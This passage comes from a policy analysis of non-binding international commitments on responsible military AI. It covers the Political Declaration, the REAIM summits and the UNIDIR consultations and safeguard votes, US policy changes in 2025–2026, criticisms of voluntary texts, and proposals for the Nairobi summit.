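How well this dilemma describes military AI depends on the measure. Testing a targeting system properly takes time, but an army that skips the tests may strike its own troops or waste munitions on non-military targets such as tractors. It therefore has a reason to test regardless of what its rival does, and the dilemma mostly disappears. But a limit on how many targets an analyst may approve in an hour could slow an army in a war, and a rival could not easily check whether the army was keeping to it. Jin also makes this point about verification, and suggests that China and the United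 States both fear that others would promise restraint and then cheat.

The texts are not binding, so a government can sign without complying. The dilemma therefore explains reluctance to slow down better than reluctance to sign. Governments that refuse to sign presumably expect signing to cause them problems, such as embarrassment when critics quote the text back at them or pressure to accept something stricter later.

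Despite the dilemma, the Netherlands endorsed the Pathways. Brekelmans said Russia and China were moving so fast that it was urgent both to develop AI and to keep working on its responsible use.

### The case for endorsing

One reason to endorse the Political Declaration is to influence later texts. Endorsing states can refine its measures or add new ones (AGORA copy), which gives a government that disagrees with Washington a way to press its case. Ireland told its parliament in April 2024 that it had endorsed the Declaration and attended the plenary, and that it used such forums to press its views on international law (Oireachtas, 2024). This reason is weaker for REAIM, where a state can take part without committing itself. China joined the ministerial dialogue in Seoul and then declined the Blueprint (Daum, *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use*, 2024). Endorsing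 the Declaration also brings little influence while the United States has the process on hold.

Help with capacity matters most to states with small defence ministries. The State Department offered endorsers expert exchanges, shared practices and training, and its November 2023 list of endorsers included Liberia, Malawi and San Marino. A country with no specialists in testing AI could gain more from this help than it would give up by signing. The help depended on American staff and money. Harjani proposes that the Nairobi summit expand regional consultations to provide some of the same help, which would give African governments in particular a practical reason to take part.

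Allies have another reason to endorse. Paul Robards, an Australian defence official, told DefenseScoop that signing was part of building trust with partners. Forces that fight together may share data and act on each other's target recommendations, so their officers need some confidence in how the other army tested its software. Common principles give allies an agreed list of questions to ask, though they do not provide that confidence by themselves. For most NATO members, the obvious missing partner is now the United States, which supplies much of the technology but has not endorsed the most detailed summit text.

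Some critics consider these texts too weak. Reuters reported in 2023 that human rights experts had complained that the Call to Action was not binding and failed to address AI-guided drones. A government that shares this view might fear that a weak text will be adopted instead of a treaty. Austria, however, endorsed the Pathways and led a working group under the Political Declaration while also sponsoring the UN resolutions on autonomous weapons.

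## Judging whether non-binding commitments work

None of these texts requires governments to report what they have done or gives anyone the right to inspect. Observers therefore have to rely on what states choose to publish and what their officials say at meetings, with some help from journalists and domestic auditors.

### What an observer can check

The easiest evidence to look for is a published policy on military AI, a description of how a state conducts legal reviews, a named official who coordinates its work on the subject, and some account of implementation. A published policy shows that a ministry has adopted principles, but not that units in the field follow them.

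Whether a policy is evidence that a commitment worked also depends on when the policy was adopted. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, is a public document that assigns responsibilities for autonomous weapons and sets guidelines for limiting failures. It partly meets several of the Political Declaration's measures, but the Declaration can't have caused it, because it took effect on 25 January 2023, three weeks before the United States launched the Declaration, and replaced a directive from 2012.

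The broadest evidence comes from five regional consultations that the REAIM hosts held in 2025. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, ran the discussions, and Afina summarises what participants said in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*. Some governments reported that the Call to Action and the Blueprint had informed their national policies, and that REAIM discussions had contributed to their legal reviews. Many African strategies date from 2024 and 2025, and participants partly credited the earlier round of consultations.

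These are governments' accounts of their own conduct, given at meetings that REAIM's sponsors convened and reported in a study that South Korea and Spain funded. The timing is also weak evidence, since many governments were writing AI strategies in those years anyway. Participants cited strategies from Azerbaijan, Egypt, Ghana, India, Kazakhstan, Kenya, the Philippines and Vietnam, but some of these are general and may not apply to the armed forces. Egypt and India had not endorsed the Pathways by July 2026.

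Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Several governments told UNIDIR they could endorse because they already had a national policy, and others said lacking one had held them back. If these accounts are right, endorsers would be more likely than non-endorsers to have a policy even if the summits had changed nothing.

Specific examples would be stronger evidence, but Afina does not name the countries in the most useful ones. One state has a military unit that checks whether AI complies with humanitarian law, and another has a framework for evaluating whether defence AI is trustworthy. An outsider can't verify either claim without knowing which state made it.

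### Which safeguards officials would keep

UNIDIR also ran a tabletop exercise at each consultation, which gives some idea of what officials would protect when short of time. In a fictional escalating conflict, participants had two months to buy three AI systems: electronic-warfare equipment, a swarm of surveillance craft, and a decision-support system that could inform decisions to use force. People from companies, universities and civil society joined the government delegates.

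For each purchase, everyone voted for three of ten safeguards. UNIDIR then calculated each safeguard's share of the votes within each region. If the votes were spread evenly, each safeguard would get 10 per cent, and a safeguard that everyone chose would get 33. The table shows five of the ten results for the decision-support system, in per cent.

| Safeguard | Africa | Asia-Pacific | Europe and North America | Latin America and Caribbean | West Asia and Middle East |
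|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated legal reviews | 17.1 | 17.9 | 16.1 | 18.5 | 17.6 |
| Supplier's duty to keep the system reliable | 20.9 | 18.9 | 16.1 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Access to training and test information | 17.1 | 14.7 | 3.2 | 14.8 | 13.2 |
| Digital forensics | 7.0 | 10.5 | 19.4 | 14.8 | 14.7 |
| Independent third-party review | 2.3 | 1.1 | 16.1 | 11.1 | 4.4 |

Legal review drew similar support in every region. Roughly half the participants in each region chose it, assuming everyone used all three votes. Independent review got few votes in most regions. Its share across the three purchases ranged from zero to 16.1 per cent, and in Asia-Pacific it got no votes for two of the three systems. Participants worried about confidentiality, and some suggested vetting the reviewers or having a parliamentary body do the review.

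The regional differences are uncertain because few people seem to have voted. Afina gives only percentages, but the Latin American figures for this system are all multiples of one twenty-seventh, which suggests about nine voters. The European and North American figures suggest about ten, and they add up to only 93 per cent in the full results. The apparent openness to outside review in Europe and North America may rest on five votes. Afina also stresses that a low score does not mean participants thought a safeguard unimportant. Still, the safeguard that would help an outsider most seems to be one that officials give up early.

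### What stays out of sight

Even a government that publishes its policy is unlikely to publish its error rates, its legal reviews of particular systems or the time its analysts spend on each target. Reports indicate that armed forces used AI targeting software against Iran in 2026, for example, but they don't show whether the software had been tested for that use or whether the people approving strikes had the training and time to question it.

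A strike that kills civilians doesn't show that a military broke its commitments, since even careful forces make mistakes. Luck can also keep a careless force from causing such deaths. An investigator would need the test records and logs to judge whether the military did what it promised.

### The United States after 2025

The hardest test of non-binding commitments is the United States, which wrote the Declaration and then let the process lapse in 2025, after the change of administration. By the time of the A Coruña summit, Horowitz and Kahn's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* described the Declaration's capacity-building as work "previously done".

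Ending the meetings is hard to reconcile with the endorsers' promise to keep talking to one another and to promote the measures abroad. But the ten measures concern how a state builds and uses its own systems, so an army could follow all of them without attending another meeting. Evidence of whether the United States follows them has to come from its domestic policy, and that evidence is mixed.

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 called for faster adoption throughout military operations. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also ordered a policy requiring companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The AI company Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred its model from lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated the company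 a supply-chain risk. Hegseth's order doesn't in itself breach the Declaration, which prohibits no type of weapon. Anthropic's contract had limited autonomous weapons more firmly than any of the texts governments had endorsed.

In June 2026, President Trump replaced the Biden administration's policy on AI in national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to speed up adoption but requires rigorous testing, trained staff, systems that people can monitor and correct, and commanders who remain accountable. Much of this overlaps with the Declaration, but the memorandum rules out "ideological bias", while the Declaration addresses unintended bias.

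In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Horowitz, who used to direct the Pentagon's policy office for emerging capabilities, sees "more continuity than change" in the memo but questions whether anyone trusts this White House to carry out the responsible part. Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, notes that the memo brings testing in-house. The Biden administration had sent frontier models to a civilian standards body for voluntary tests. In-house tests may well be more relevant to military use, but outsiders will probably see fewer of the results.

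The memorandum also ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (by 3 September 2026) and a review every year. The order doesn't prove that the Pentagon issued an update, so an observer should look for the new text and compare it with the 2023 version, starting with the definitions. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains that the directive works partly by defining levels of autonomy. Narrowing a definition could therefore remove a weapon from senior review, and widening it could add one, without any change to the weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that selects targets as a weapon system in its own right, which could extend the rules to tools they don't now cover.

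Better evidence on implementation comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In 2022 the Pentagon published a plan of 64 tasks to put its responsible-AI principles into practice. By April 2026, 29 were still incomplete, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), a second-hand account of GAO's October report. The Pentagon had therefore completed 55 per cent, against its targets of 76 per cent for fiscal year 2025 and 84 per cent for 2026. The division supporting the work had filled three of its ten posts. GAO also found that the Pentagon tracked finished tasks but had no metrics for the implementation of responsible AI itself.

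These figures don't show that the United States is breaking the ten measures, since the plan is older than the Declaration and does not match it item by item. The delay is also not all due to Trump, because the April figure was still below the 56 per cent planned for fiscal year 2024, so the Pentagon had already missed a target under Biden. The shortfall was visible because there was a published list of tasks with target dates and an auditor with access, neither of which the Declaration requires of endorsers.

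The division's workload will probably grow. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to deploy their systems on classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. Hegseth also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reports an initial target date of 1 October 2027.

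### Criticisms and replies

Some participants in the 2025 consultations complained that non-binding texts lead to uneven implementation because each state decides for itself what to apply. They also noted that the texts set the same expectations for states with and without advanced AI industries. A defender can answer that treaties don't enforce themselves either. Horowitz and Kahn add that armed forces now want to work out how to use AI safely and effectively, which suggests that practical help may achieve more than penalties would. But help does not remove the prisoner's dilemma states face over limits that could slow their armies down.

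Critics also complain that "responsible" is vague, and governments do disagree about what it means. Some told UNIDIR that AI that makes weapons more lethal cannot be responsible, while others saw adopting AI within the law as part of acting responsibly. Defenders usually reply that agreeing on definitions can take a very long time. After more than a decade of UN talks, states still dispute whether a definition of autonomous weapons should include the word "lethal", and whether such a weapon must identify targets as well as select them. Palayer and Bruun attribute these seemingly technical disputes to a deeper disagreement about how many weapons the rules should cover. Still, vague wording makes it hard to tell when a state has broken its commitments.

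Critics also object that the texts prohibit nothing. In the UN talks, support is growing for a two-tier approach, which would ban autonomous weapons that nobody could use in compliance with humanitarian law and restrict the rest. Opponents of new rules answer that existing law is sufficient, but what that law requires is disputed. The United States regards human control and judgement as useful guidance, not a legal duty. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) think the law already requires both implicitly. If they are right, a text that only recommends human judgement understates states' existing legal duties.

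Supporters of a treaty worry that non-binding texts draw attention away from it, but there is little evidence that REAIM has diverted governments. The UN secretary-general and the ICRC's president called for a legally binding instrument when talks on autonomous weapons opened in New York in May 2025. That September, 42 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons said they were ready to negotiate a new instrument, without specifying whether it should be binding. They included Spain, which was about to host a REAIM summit, and Pakistan, which had just co-hosted a consultation.

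The Netherlands and South Korea, which founded REAIM, did not join. The Dutch may have stayed out because one of their diplomats chaired the talks. The worry that an extra forum strains budgets and staff is more justified for small foreign ministries. Some states told UNIDIR that they would put the UN first because they had limited money and staff for international meetings.

A newer criticism, made in SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026), is that companies' participation could give them undue influence over policies and standards. Governments insist that they alone make the decisions, but SIPRI points out that formal control does not guarantee independent judgement. The case for including companies is that rules written without them may be unworkable.

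Much depends on whether officials know enough to question what companies tell them, and many governments admit to gaps in expertise. In UNIDIR's exercise, many participants wanted full control of a system's maintenance, but most of them said their states lacked the people to do it. Microsoft also helps fund the UNIDIR programme that ran the consultations. UNIDIR discloses this, and the funding is not evidence that Microsoft influenced the findings, but SIPRI warned about ties of this kind.

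### What the UN and treaty talks have produced

Defenders of REAIM say that states can agree on voluntary texts quickly. The UN talks have so far produced meetings, a report and draft language, but no new obligations.

| Step | Result | New duties for states |
|---|---|---|
| General Assembly resolution 79/239 (2024) | The secretary-general collected views from states, companies and others and published a first report on military AI in 2025 | None |
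| General Assembly resolution 80/58 (2025) | An informal exchange in Geneva in June 2026 | None |
| First Committee resolution (30 October 2026) | Structured dialogues in Geneva in 2027 and 2028 | None |
| Expert group on autonomous weapons | A draft "rolling text", which 42 states wanted to use as a basis for negotiation | None |

According to SIPRI, states have not yet agreed in the UN or in REAIM on what policy they ultimately want, and the dialogues of 2027 and 2028 are supposed to take up that question. Any UN rules on military AI as a whole would therefore come several years after the Blueprint.

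Many governments prefer the UN because it has known rules of procedure and gives every member a seat. REAIM's supporters claim some credit for the UN resolutions. This is plausible, since REAIM's two founders also sponsored the resolutions, and the 2024 resolution invited views from companies, as REAIM had done. But it is hard to prove, because the founders could have gone to the UN without holding the summits first.

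The talks on autonomous weapons are slower but more precise. During 2025, most states in the expert group accepted the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", although India and Israel had reservations. The group's mandate runs only to the end of 2026. A mandate to negotiate would need consensus among the convention's members, at their review conference in November 2026 or at a later meeting. Palayer and Bruun note that states could instead move the talks to the General Assembly, which does not need consensus, or outside the UN, as they did for the treaties on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008.

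### Proposals for Nairobi

A significant share of the participants in the 2025 consultations wanted REAIM to move from principles to practice. The Nairobi summit could do this by setting up working groups instead of producing another outcome document. A fourth document would lead to another count of signatures, but governments that won't sign it could still join a group on testing or legal review. Some probably would, since many states that had not endorsed the Blueprint kept coming to the consultations.

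Horowitz and Kahn want REAIM to take over some of the capacity-building that the United States used to lead. They would keep participation open to the United States and China but not worry about how much either takes part. The capacity-building would need funding, and participants in the consultations were already concerned about cuts to international aid.

Guidance on buying AI would be a good place to start, because most of the states consulted expect to buy it from abroad. Afina lists a proposal to set baseline expectations for suppliers, which could cover training data, test results and the disclosure of faults a company finds after the sale. Another proposal is to design guiding principles jointly with industry. Given SIPRI's warning, governments should probably settle their own requirements before they meet with the companies.

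Participants also asked for a strategy with short-term and long-term goals, a single contact point for REAIM, and a way to pass on knowledge when officials change jobs. These measures would help the summits continue, but they wouldn't show whether anyone keeps their commitments. A proposed repository of good practices would come closer to showing this if governments put their names to the entries.

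Nairobi could go further by asking each government for a short annual report listing its current policy, the official responsible, the number of systems it has put through legal review and the tasks it has not finished. Governments would leave some items blank to protect secrets, but others could at least see which ones.
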